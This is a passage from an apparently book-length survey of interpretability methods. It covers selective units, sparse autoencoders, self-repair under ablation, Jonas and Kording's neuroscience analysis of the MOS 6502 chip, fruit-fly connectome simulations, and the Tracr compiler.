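*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) also points out that ablation can show whether a trained network uses selective units, but not whether it needed to learn them. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a training term that discouraged class selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), their networks did not need selectivity, and in some cases learning it made them worse. The role of selectivity may also change during training, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that ablating class-selective units did more damage early in training than later.

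In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) looked for selective neurons in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They used hospital emergency records, with diagnostic codes as the concepts. Less than 1% of the neurons were both significantly associated with a particular concept and selective for it. The measure depends on which concepts the researcher includes. It also records association without ablation, so it can't show that even these neurons matter to the predictions.

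### Why the units may be the wrong axes

As with cells, one can rotate a layer's activity without losing information, provided that the next layer's weights rotate to match. If x is the activity and W those weights, then for any rotation R

W x = (W R⁻¹)(R x).

After the rotation, each axis mixes many units, and a unit that responded only to beds disappears into the mixture.

The argument has a gap, because networks apply a non-linear function to each unit separately. Setting negative activities to zero before a rotation gives a different result from doing so afterwards, so the network's own axes have a special status. To measure how much this matters, Zhou and colleagues rotated a layer at random, removed one axis of the rotated space, and rotated back. This did less damage to any single class than removing a unit did. In those networks the unit axes were better than arbitrary ones, though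 some other set might have been better still. The task didn't fix what the units represented, however. When the network was trained with dropout, which silenced a random half of the layer's units at each step, information about classes spread across units, far fewer units matched a concept, and accuracy fell by 2%.

Language models give less reason to favour individual units. Most are transformers, which alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. All the layers read from and add to the same running list of numbers, the residual stream. The non-linear functions act inside the layers, so there is little to make the information in the stream line up with its individual entries.

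A rotation also can't produce more axes than there are units, and a network may represent more properties than that. Suppose two units represent three properties as three directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one property is present at a time, one can identify it from the direction of the activity. But no rotation of the two axes gives each property its own axis, so at least one unit will respond to several unrelated properties. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Separating the three properties requires more directions than there are units.

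### How a sparse autoencoder chooses directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such a list. It takes the activity x of one layer and calculates feature activities f, then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = σ(E x + b), x̂ = D f + c.

E and D are tables of weights, b and c are constants, and σ turns negative values into zero. Each column of D is a direction in the space of population states. That direction is the feature, and the corresponding entry of f is how strongly it is present. There are usually many more features than units. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

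‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activity and its copy. S(f) is a sparsity penalty, often the sum of the feature activities, which grows when many features are active at once. The number λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up for sparsity. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k most active features for each input.

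This is close to Barlow's dogma of a complete representation with few active neurons. The method also goes back to Bruno Olshausen and David Field's 1990s work on sparse coding in visual cortex.

Many of the resulting features are easier to interpret than units. But the objective depends only on the activity x, not on what the rest of the network does with it. Showing that the network also computes with these features therefore requires separate evidence.

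### Features that change with the size of the dictionary

Researchers choose the number of features, called the dictionary size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough dictionary would yield one correct set of features. They called a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete, and made of units that can't be divided further.

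Earlier, in 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Splitting would be harmless if larger dictionaries only added detail. To check, Leask and colleagues moved features between autoencoders of different sizes, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. When they added a feature from the 1,536-feature dictionary to the 768-feature one, the reconstruction sometimes improved, as with a feature for the phrase "make sure", which means that the smaller dictionary had been missing something. In other cases the reconstruction got worse, because the smaller dictionary already contained the information and now counted it twice. In the larger dictionary, 657 features had no close match in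 the smaller one.

Small dictionaries are incomplete, but large ones can merge separate features into one. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with room for nine can give every combination its own feature, so that a blue square activates only one. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activity perfectly, but if the colour and shape directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, the penalty on summed activity is 2 for the pair and √2 (about 1.4) for the combined feature. The objective therefore favours "blue square" even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

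Leask and colleagues looked for features that are combinations of simpler ones by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a first, which had 49,152 features. The second had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each original. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. In a multiple-choice test, a language model given only the descriptions of the pieces picked the right original out of five 73% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The pieces also resembled the features of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size, but they accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

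They advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task. A feature can be useful for detecting or steering a property without being one of the network's own units. To show that it is a good tool, researchers have to compare it with simpler ones, such as the difference between the average activity on texts with the property and on texts without it. Even if the feature clearly did better, that would not show which units the network computes with.

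### Features that change between training runs

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders can learn substantially different features even if they differ only in their random initial weights. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured this for individual features in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. They counted two features as a match if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. They called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%.

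In the main setup 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable. Longer training lowered the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%. The type of autoencoder made a bigger difference, as a few of their results show:

| Type | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
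| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most repeatable method gave the least accurate reconstruction. Repeatability also doesn't prove that a feature belongs to the network, since an autoencoder could find the same "blue square" every time even if the network has no such feature. These figures compare only the directions in D. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also requires the weights in E, which determine when a feature is active, to match, and this stricter criterion can only lower the count of matching features.

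The unstable features mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their automatically written descriptions more often concerned spelling or punctuation. When Gerasimov and colleagues deleted features from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2, deleting stable features worsened the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones.

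As a group, however, the unstable features occupied much the same part of the space from run to run. This part was smaller than the one the stable features occupied, with an effective dimension of about 59 to 65% of the full space against 80 to 81%. Gerasimov and colleagues constructed an artificial example that shows how this can happen. It had 100 true features in a space of 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and the other 20 all lying in one plane, and each data point was the sum of eight features. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but a typical feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. The plane itself was recoverable, but the data don't determine which directions within it were used, because two numbers describe any position in a plane and 20 directions can add up to the same position in many ways.

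That mechanism is enough to produce unstable features, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains all of those in GPT-2. Also, 60% of the space is not a small region. Still, the result suggests that for some of the activity, the subspace is better to study than any list of directions in it. The result doesn't show whether the subspace also gives a closed description, because the researchers compared where features lie and did not test whether activity in the subspace predicts what later layers do.

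### Self-repair

Researchers use ablation to find out which units, features or layers matter, on the assumption that the rest of the network carries on as before. In language models it often doesn't. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a model with 7 billion weights as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport a certain player plays. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the score of the model's preferred next word, which they could calculate because the final state of the residual stream is a sum of the layers' outputs. The total effect is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt and let the later layers respond.

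In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though later layers also lost an input they were using. When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading word's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the loss.

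Suppose one layer adds 10 points to the score, but later layers make up 70% of the drop when it is removed. Another layer adds 4 points, and nothing makes up for its removal. Ablating the first lowers the score by 3 points and ablating the second lowers it by 4, so ranking layers by ablation puts the second above the first, even though the first adds more.

A component whose removal changes nothing may have either of two different roles. McGrath and colleagues show this with a toy model in which the output is y = x + f, where x is a component with a normal value of 5 and f is a later response to it. If f always cancels x, the component does nothing useful, and the output is 0 with or without it. If f is 0 while x is intact and becomes 5 when x is missing, the component normally produces all of the output, but the output is still 5 without it. Ablation therefore has the same result in both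 systems.

It is unclear why a network would learn this, since it never loses a layer in normal use. Researchers had suspected dropout, which silences parts of the network during training, but the model in this study was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally damage a component by accident and so reward robustness.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for individual attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, in the language model Pythia-1B over a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed it, but the repair was imperfect, so removing a head still made a small, noticeable difference. A large effect from ablation therefore still shows that the network depends on the component in some way, but a small effect is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Some of the selective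 units that Morcos and colleagues removed with little loss of performance may have had substitutes, although the evidence for self-repair comes from language models, not image classifiers.

Silencing part of a brain can instead make it look more essential than it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* describes experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' song at once, while birds with a permanent lesion there recovered. The sudden silencing had misled because it also disturbed circuits further along. An experiment on mice preparing a movement shows how to detect when one brain area can compensate for another. When experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, its activity had not recovered by the end of the preparation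 period. Either side could maintain the plan and restore the other, and silencing only one side would not have revealed this. McGrath and colleagues likewise call for ablating several components at once, and they leave open whether individual features in a network compensate for one another as its layers do.

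## Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

Tuning and ablation can both mislead, and in a brain or a language model the mistake may go unnoticed because nobody has the correct explanation to check the results against. One solution is to test the methods on a machine that engineers already understand. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined biologists trying to repair a transistor radio of about a hundred parts by sorting the parts by shape and colour and removing them one at a time. They would find a wire that the radio needs to play music, but they probably couldn't fix a radio whose tunable parts were out of adjustment, because those parts look and connect just as they do in a working radio.

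In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated the transistors of the MOS 6502 chip as neurons, recorded all of them, and analysed the recordings with standard neuroscience methods. The chip ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari Video Game System.

### The chip and the engineer's account of it

A transistor in this chip is a switch with three terminals. Before the study, a team called Visual6502 dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wires. This gave them a netlist, which lists this chip's 3,510 switching transistors and the connections between them. Jonas and Kording compare it to a complete connectome, the wiring diagram of a nervous system.

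A simulator built from the netlist calculates the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording used it to run ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as one behaviour. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and lacked the hardware for the controls. The recordings therefore cover only the games starting up.

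An engineer would explain the chip in terms of a few modules. An instruction fetcher reads the next instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other modules on and off. Registers, each holding one byte, store the numbers in use, and an arithmetic logic unit combines them. To add two numbers, the decoder enables the arithmetic logic unit, which adds the contents of two registers and stores the total. The next instruction might copy that total to memory. The games run as long sequences of such steps.

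The modules are made of smaller parts. The arithmetic unit contains a byte adder made of one-bit adders. Each one-bit adder takes one binary digit from each number, plus any carry from the position to its right, and produces a digit and a carry. To add 3 and 1 (011 and 001 in binary), the rightmost adder gives 0 and carries 1, the next gives 0 and carries 1, and the last gives 1, which makes 100, or 4. A one-bit adder is made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

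This account is a closed description, like the software in Rosas and colleagues' example, because the contents of registers and memory determine the result of the next instruction. It also gave Jonas and Kording a clear standard for judging methods, since a good method applied to the transistors should lead towards the registers, the decoder and the adders.

### Wiring and lesions

One analysis used only the chip's wiring. In 2015, Jonas and Kording published an algorithm that sorts the cells in a connectome into types according to their connections and the distances between them, and applied it to the part of the chip that contains three of its registers. One type it found consisted of transistors that follow the chip's clock and hold stored values. Two others consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa. Another type controlled when the registers read from and wrote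 to the data bus, a shared set of wires.

These are real functional roles, and the algorithm separated them without any recordings. But it outputs unlabeled groups of transistors, and only someone who already knows what a register is could label them. The chip has only one physical type of switching transistor, so the "types" are positions in a circuit, though they are easy to misread as different kinds of component.

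Jonas and Kording then lesioned the transistors one at a time, by holding each one on, and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game. Of these lesions, 1,560 prevented this in all three games, 200 in two and 186 in only one, while 1,565 had no effect.

A neuroscientist who found the 186 in an animal might report a set of Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that any game may use. For example, the chip subtracts by inverting the digits of one number and then adding. If only one of the three games subtracted in its opening code, the transistors that invert digits would be essential to that game alone. They would still not be specific to it, because a fourth game that subtracted would also fail without them.

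The test was also coarse, since a lesion that crashed the game a second after the first frame would have counted as harmless. Lesioning a transistor that is normally on throughout the start-up would also have counted as harmless, because forcing it on changes nothing. Forcing transistors off could well have produced a different list.

More careful lesions would not have solved the main problem. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had imagined a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and selects the few whose only problem is video output. The damage in these computers overlaps on the video card. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video, but she still doesn't know how it produces a picture.

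### Recordings from single transistors and regions

To measure tuning, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the console's most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Some had a single preferred brightness, much as a cell in visual cortex has a preferred angle, and others had more complicated tuning curves. None of the five example transistors in the study was directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that the tuning reflects differences between stages of the game. If one stage draws a dark background and also happens to use a certain counter, the counter's transistors will look tuned to darkness.

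This test put tuning analysis at a greater disadvantage than many vision experiments do. Hubel and Wiesel chose what the cat saw and could vary the angle of an edge while keeping the rest the same. In Space Invaders, the chip itself produces the brightness, and nobody varied brightness independently of everything else the chip was doing. The test more closely resembles experiments that relate a cell's activity to an animal's own behaviour.

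The next method analyzes many transistors at once. At any moment, 64 transistors form a pattern of ons and offs, which neuroscientists call a spike word. Jonas and Kording found that the transistors were not independent, even though most pairs were only weakly correlated. When they shuffled the data to make the transistors independent, the number that spiked together no longer matched the recording.

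Weak correlations can add up in this way because there are so many pairs. Suppose every pair of the 64 transistors has a correlation of 0.02. One transistor's activity then accounts for only 0.04% of the variance in another's, but the variance of the number active at once is 1 + 63 × 0.02 = 2.26 times what it would be if they were independent. Neuroscientists had found the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strongly coordinated activity in recordings of neurons, and they often take it as a clue to how the cells interact. The chip produces it with very simple interactions, so we can learn little from these statistics about how the parts interact.

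Electrodes in a brain can also pick up the summed activity of many nearby cells, the local field potential. Jonas and Kording imitated this by adding up the switching of transistors within a region and smoothing the result. As in a brain, each region had its own rhythms, and the power at different frequencies roughly followed a power law. Some neuroscientists interpret this pattern as a sign that the brain organises itself near a critical point between order and disorder, which makes little sense for a chip. The rhythms were by-products of the computation, and their frequencies and locations revealed little about how information flowed.

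They then used these regional signals to work out which regions influence which. Granger causality compares two predictions of a signal Y. One uses only the past of Y, and the other also uses the past of another signal, X. If adding X improves the prediction, X is said to Granger-cause Y. Rosas's test for closure makes the same comparison, with the summary as Y and the parts as X. The regions included two parts of the decoder, the registers, the accumulator (a register used in arithmetic) and the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero. Jonas and Kording knew how these really interact, so they could check some of the results:

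| Result of the analysis | Is it correct? |
|---|---|
| The decoder influences the status bits | yes |
| The registers influence the accumulator | yes |
| The two parts of the decoder influence each other (in Donkey Kong) | no, they work independently |
| The accumulator does not influence the registers (in Pitfall) | no, it does |

Both mistakes have plausible explanations. The two parts of the decoder respond to the same instructions, and if one responds slightly later, the other's activity will help predict its activity even though neither affects the other. In Pitfall, the opening code may seldom have moved a value from the accumulator to the registers. The analysis can detect only influences that occurred during the recording, while the chip's wiring allows many more. Even a perfect list of influences between regions would not show what the regions compute.

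### Analysing all the transistors together

All of these methods deal with single transistors, samples of them or regional averages. Supporters of the population doctrine might expect better results from a method that uses the whole chip at once. Jonas and Kording therefore recorded all 3,510 transistors and applied non-negative matrix factorization. It approximates the table of recorded activity, X, as a product of two smaller tables,

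X ≈ W H.

Each component has a weight for every transistor (in W) and a level that varies over time (in H). Weights and levels can't be negative, so components can only add to one another. Jonas and Kording used six components because that number gave the most interpretable results when they compared them by hand. They then compared each component's time course with 25 signals whose role in the chip they knew.

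Some of the matches were good. Two components each followed one phase of the chip's two-phase clock, and a third followed the read-write signal, which indicates whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it. An engineer would learn almost nothing from these matches, though in an animal experiment they would count as a success, and researchers might conclude that these variables matter to the system. The clock times every operation, so its rhythm appears in much of the chip's activity, and a method that looks for shared patterns is likely to find it. The patterns that distinguish one instruction from another are harder to find because fewer transistors share them.

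The clock also shows that a closed description can be useless for explaining what a chip does. Its phases alternate whatever the chip is computing, so the present phase predicts the next one perfectly, and information about the other transistors would add nothing. But the phases are the same in Donkey Kong as in Pitfall, and they would be the same if the chip were adding the wrong numbers. The contents of the registers and memory are also a closed description, and they do explain what the chip does. A researcher who looked only for descriptions that predict their own future could easily choose the clock instead.

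Jonas and Kording give several reasons why the factorization fell short. They recorded only the start-up of three games, so many of the processor's operations may hardly appear in the data. The method is linear, but transistors, like neurons, interact non-linearly. It also produces a flat list of components, which cannot represent the chip's hierarchy of gates, adders and modules. The first limitation applies to recordings of single transistors as well as to recordings of all of them, so the study gives no reason to prefer populations to single elements.

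### What the chip can tell us about brains

Jonas and Kording tested whether a researcher can find the higher level by studying the lower one, and the methods, as they used them, did not find it. The result does not count against the claim that the lower level determines the higher one, since the study depended on a netlist that reproduced the games. The chip is also not evidence that every higher-level description must refer to the parts, because the engineer's account does not refer to them.

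Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, argue that an accurate simulation does not amount to understanding, because it can be as complicated as the system itself. They require a short summary that someone can use to change the system. For a new behaviour that we want from the circuit, the summary should lead to the smallest set of changes that produces it, where each change alters what one element computes at one moment. The limit on length rules out storing a full simulation and trying every possible change. Jonas and Kording's lesions fall far short of this standard, because they show how to stop Donkey Kong from running but not which transistors to alter to make the chip subtract instead of add.

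Gurushankar and Grover prove that, under certain assumptions, no general procedure can meet this standard for every possible system, even with complete access to the system's workings. Their proof relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless the answer is the same for all programs. The result does not rule out understanding a particular brain or chip, and they give examples of simple systems that meet the standard, including a network that computes the fast Fourier transform.

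People can also change a system successfully without understanding it. Kamoun (2017), replying to Lazebnik in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, compares the genome to software and the organism to hardware, and argues that biologists can use genome editing to "hack" an organism without deeply understanding its complexity. If so, a successful repair is weak evidence of understanding, which is one reason to ask for a short summary as well.

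Jonas and Kording's main reservation is that they had no control over the code the chip was running. If the processor had repeated a single operation, such as adding two numbers, the lesions that stopped it would have pointed to the transistors involved in addition. They left this out because neuroscientists can't yet make a brain do only one thing. But neuroscientists can often isolate a function better than the three games did, as in the experiment that compared monkeys' ability to find faces with their ability to find bodies and objects. Running the games was more like letting an animal do as it pleased and recording what happened.

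The chip also differs from a brain in ways that could make the methods look either worse or better than they are. It should be easier to understand because it is small and deterministic, and Jonas and Kording could record and lesion every part of it. But it is also a general-purpose machine whose same few parts can run any program. Donkey Kong and Pitfall use the same wiring and differ only in what is stored in memory, so lesions could hardly have found parts dedicated to either game. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a large mammalian brain has far more functional specialisation than this processor. Tuning and lesions might therefore work better on a brain, though Jonas and Kording warn that its apparent division into specialised areas may be partly an illusion.

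*The Giant Hippocampus* argues instead that the study lacked a prior theory of which structures perform which roles, not data. Jonas and Kording similarly say that they could have searched for an adder had they known that microprocessors contain them. On this view, the study failed because it applied each method only once, whereas a working scientist would guess at a structure and design the next experiment to test the guess. Jonas and Kording reply that this approach works if the brain is simple enough for someone to guess a good model of it, but may never converge if it isn't.

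*The Giant Hippocampus* also predicts that the difficulty will grow with size, since GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has about 175 billion parameters, roughly 50 million times the chip's number of transistors. This ratio exaggerates the gap because a parameter is more like a connection than a transistor. Jonas and Kording proposed testing methods on processors before applying them to brains, and researchers have since built artificial networks with known algorithms for the same purpose.

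### Predicting activity from the fly's wiring

Several groups have now built simulations from the wiring of the fruit fly *Drosophila*. They have less to work with than someone simulating a chip from its netlist, because engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its input. A connectome shows which neurons connect, and through how many synapses, but not how strongly each synapse acts or how quickly each cell responds, so researchers have to fill in those properties.

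Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used training to fill in what the wiring between neurons doesn't specify. They modelled 64 types of cell in the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion. The model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, arranged in 721 repeating columns that each handle one small part of the visual field. They took the wiring from electron microscopy and used data on the cells' chemical signals to determine whether each connection excites or inhibits.

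To simplify their model, Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that all cells of a type behave identically and that the wiring is the same in every column. The model's cells do not spike, and their voltage leaks away at a constant rate. A connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses, with one scale factor for each pair of cell types. This left 734 unknown numbers: a speed of response and a resting voltage for each cell type, and the scale factors. The researchers found values for these without using recordings from neurons, by training the network to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of motion at each point in a video.

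Training produced 50 networks with the same wiring but different values for the unknown numbers. Lappalainen and colleagues compared the networks' responses with 26 published studies. Experiments had shown whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or darker. The median response of the 50 networks was right for all 32, and the network that performed best on the training task was right for 30. The ensemble also correctly identified T4 cells as sensitive to the direction of moving bright edges, T5 cells as sensitive to the direction of moving dark edges, and their main input cells as insensitive to direction. Some predictions were wrong, such as the response of a cell type called Tm4 to brief flashes.

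Other sets of networks tested how much each ingredient contributed. Networks with the full wiring and its signs, but random values for the 734 numbers, were still good at predicting the preference for bright or dark but poor at predicting sensitivity to direction. Networks trained on the task with only the average connections between cell types, not the connections of individual cells, predicted activity poorly overall.

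Lappalainen and colleagues knew from decades of research that this circuit detects motion, and they used this higher-level knowledge, through the training task, to determine lower-level details. Jonas and Kording did not do this in the chip experiment because they deliberately left out what they knew about the chip's design.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,400 neurons, nearly the whole central brain of the fly, as simple spiking cells, without training the model. Most of the parameter values came from earlier studies of flies. The only free parameter was the strength of a single synapse's effect, which was the same for every synapse. They then activated the neurons that taste sugar and observed which others responded, in particular a motor neuron that helps to extend the fly's proboscis (its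 feeding tube). At a moderate level of stimulation, this motor neuron fired in every simulation. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one simulation out of 100.

Shiu and colleagues also tested the model against living flies, using light to switch on particular cells. Out of 106 cell types, the model predicted that 11 would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. So did 4 of the other 95. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but always guessing "no" would have been right about 92, because only 14 types made the fly extend its proboscis. The 10 correct predictions out of 11 are better evidence. Across all 164 predictions that could be tested, 91% agreed with the experiments, or 84% without this group of cell types.

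One of the tests shows what a simulation adds to a wiring diagram. Two groups of sensory neurons in the fly's antennae connect directly to the same neuron in the grooming circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly excite this neuron, and recordings from flies confirmed it, although the diagram alone suggests that both groups would excite it. In the model, the second group also excites three cells that inhibit the target neuron, and silencing those cells lets the second group's signal through. Nobody had yet tested this explanation in a fly.

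The model's failures follow from its assumptions. Every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. In a real brain, many cells are active all the time, and inhibiting an inhibitory cell can release the cells it was holding back. Shiu and colleagues think this is why the model missed the effect of a cell type called Phantom, which inhibits another inhibitory cell. The model also leaves out electrical connections between cells, internal states such as hunger, and chemical signals that spread beyond the synapse. Another cell type it got wrong appears to depend on such a chemical signal.

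*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) extends this approach to 172,433 neurons, including those of the nerve cord, and keeps every parameter at the value Shiu and colleagues had used. Keeping these values makes it harder to argue that they were adjusted to fit the behaviour. In one test, certain synapses weakened in the presence of dopamine while a simulated fly foraged, and the fly then turned away from the odour. According to the paper, however, a connectome alone often does not determine how a network behaves, and signals in the worm *C. elegans* spread differently from what the anatomy predicts.

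### Several explanations for the same wiring

The 50 networks trained by Lappalainen and colleagues show how much the wiring can leave undetermined. They sorted the networks by the responses of one subtype of T4 cell, which in real flies prefers upward motion. The cell preferred upward motion in one group of networks, downward motion in another, and neither in a third. The three groups did the training task almost equally well, with average errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. The upward and downward groups differed because two types of input cell had swapped their preferences for bright and dark.

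The best-performing group was the correct one, and networks with lower error across the whole ensemble tended to have more realistic tuning in T4, T5 and their inputs (a correlation of 0.60). This relationship may not be enough to let researchers choose among networks without recording from cells. Karaneen and colleagues retrained such ensembles in a 2026 study and found that similar task performance does not reliably identify the networks whose tuning matches experiments, according to Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*. Recordings are a safer guide. In the ensemble of Lappalainen and colleagues, knowing the true preference of the one T4 subtype was enough to select networks in which the two input cells were also right.

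Dhawan then tested whether explanations found in one of the 50 networks hold in the others. In 40 of the networks, silencing the output of the T4 and T5 cells left the response to motion intact in at most two of eight test clips. In the other ten, the response stayed intact in more than two. An automatic search for a small set of cell types that could give T4 and T5 their normal tuning succeeded in 25 of the networks and failed in the other 25. A researcher who had trained and dissected only one network could have seen the search succeed or fail, without knowing that the opposite result was just as common.

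Dhawan also tested the networks on a stimulus that was not used to train them. Flies turn when they see a stationary pattern that repeatedly brightens gradually and then darkens abruptly, and this response depends on their T4 and T5 cells. Dhawan had predicted that at least 35 of the 50 networks would report motion in the direction in which flies turn, and that this direction would reverse when the pattern was reversed. Only three networks reported motion in the predicted direction for either version of the pattern, and none did for both. The networks reproduce much of what the cells do in standard tests, but they lack whatever causes the illusion in flies.

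Even when a model's output is right, its specific wiring may not be the reason. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, simulated the leg circuits of two flies, with more than 10,000 neurons each, and compared each with 30 or more randomly rewired versions that kept some of the original structure. They measured rhythm and the alternation of opposing muscles, both of which walking needs. Rhythm was common among the rewired networks, and in one fly 19 of 40 could reach a stronger rhythm than the real wiring could. But none alternated as well as the real wiring. On a scale where 1 means that opposing groups of motor neurons alternate perfectly and negative values mean that they are active together, the real network scored 0.31 in one fly and 0.17 in the other, while the rewired networks scored at most 0.15 in the first and 0.08 in the second.

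Guan and colleagues traced the difference to an arrangement that the physiologist Charles Sherrington proposed more than a century ago, in which neurons that excite one muscle also inhibit its opponent. Both real networks had it and none of the rewired ones did. When they moved connections between the opposing groups of motor neurons, while keeping the strength of each neuron's input nearly the same, the alternation disappeared in both flies. In one fly, the result met all the criteria they had fixed in advance. In the other, the effect went the same way but missed some of the criteria, partly because fewer motor neurons stayed active. They found the arrangement by computing an index designed to detect it. Jonas and Kording could have run the same kind of search on the chip if they had let themselves look for an adder.

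Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, likewise started from an idea about what to look for. From the wiring of the fly's visual system, he predicted that six cell types belong to a circuit for seeing shapes and respond to the local angle of a pattern, much like the cells Hubel and Wiesel found in cats. He left these predictions for later experiments to check.

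A different approach searches the wiring for groups of cells that work independently, without deciding beforehand what they should do. In a linear network, some weighted sums of the activity evolve independently of everything else, as 2x₁ + 3x₂ did in the first two-unit network. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* applies this approach to the fly's brain and finds that small, independent subsets of neurons describe the dynamics best, so that stimulating one subset has little effect outside it. If that held in the living brain, researchers would have found a closed description of each subset from the wiring alone. However, the result depends on treating the brain as a linear system, with connection strengths inferred from the anatomy. The paper proposes experiments that stimulate neurons and measure how far the effects spread.

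## Interpretability methods tested on networks whose workings are known

Jonas and Kording could check the methods they tried on the microprocessor because engineers had designed it. Nobody designs a language model's algorithm, so researchers who want the same kind of check have to build networks whose algorithm they already know. They have compiled programs into weights, trained networks to contain a chosen circuit, and generated artificial activity from a known list of features. They have also tested methods on networks with random weights, which have no learned algorithm to find.

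### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do. An operation on each token separately becomes an MLP layer. An operation that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head, which outputs a weighted average of the information at all positions.

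One program works out, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every x with a 1 and everything else with a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input "xacx" this gives:

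| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The program gives a share because attention heads average. Multiplying it by the position would give a count.

Tracr works out how the operations depend on each other and what values each can produce. It then translates each operation into a hand-built block, assigns the blocks to layers in an order that respects the dependencies, and gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. In this example, 12 of the stream's 14 dimensions hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. An MLP layer reads the token and writes is_x. In the next layer, an attention head working at position 3 puts a weight of one third on each of the first three positions, reads their is_x values of 1, 0 and 0, and writes 1/3 to frac_prevs. The network's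 other two layers do nothing, and are there because Tracr's networks always alternate attention and MLP layers, starting with attention.

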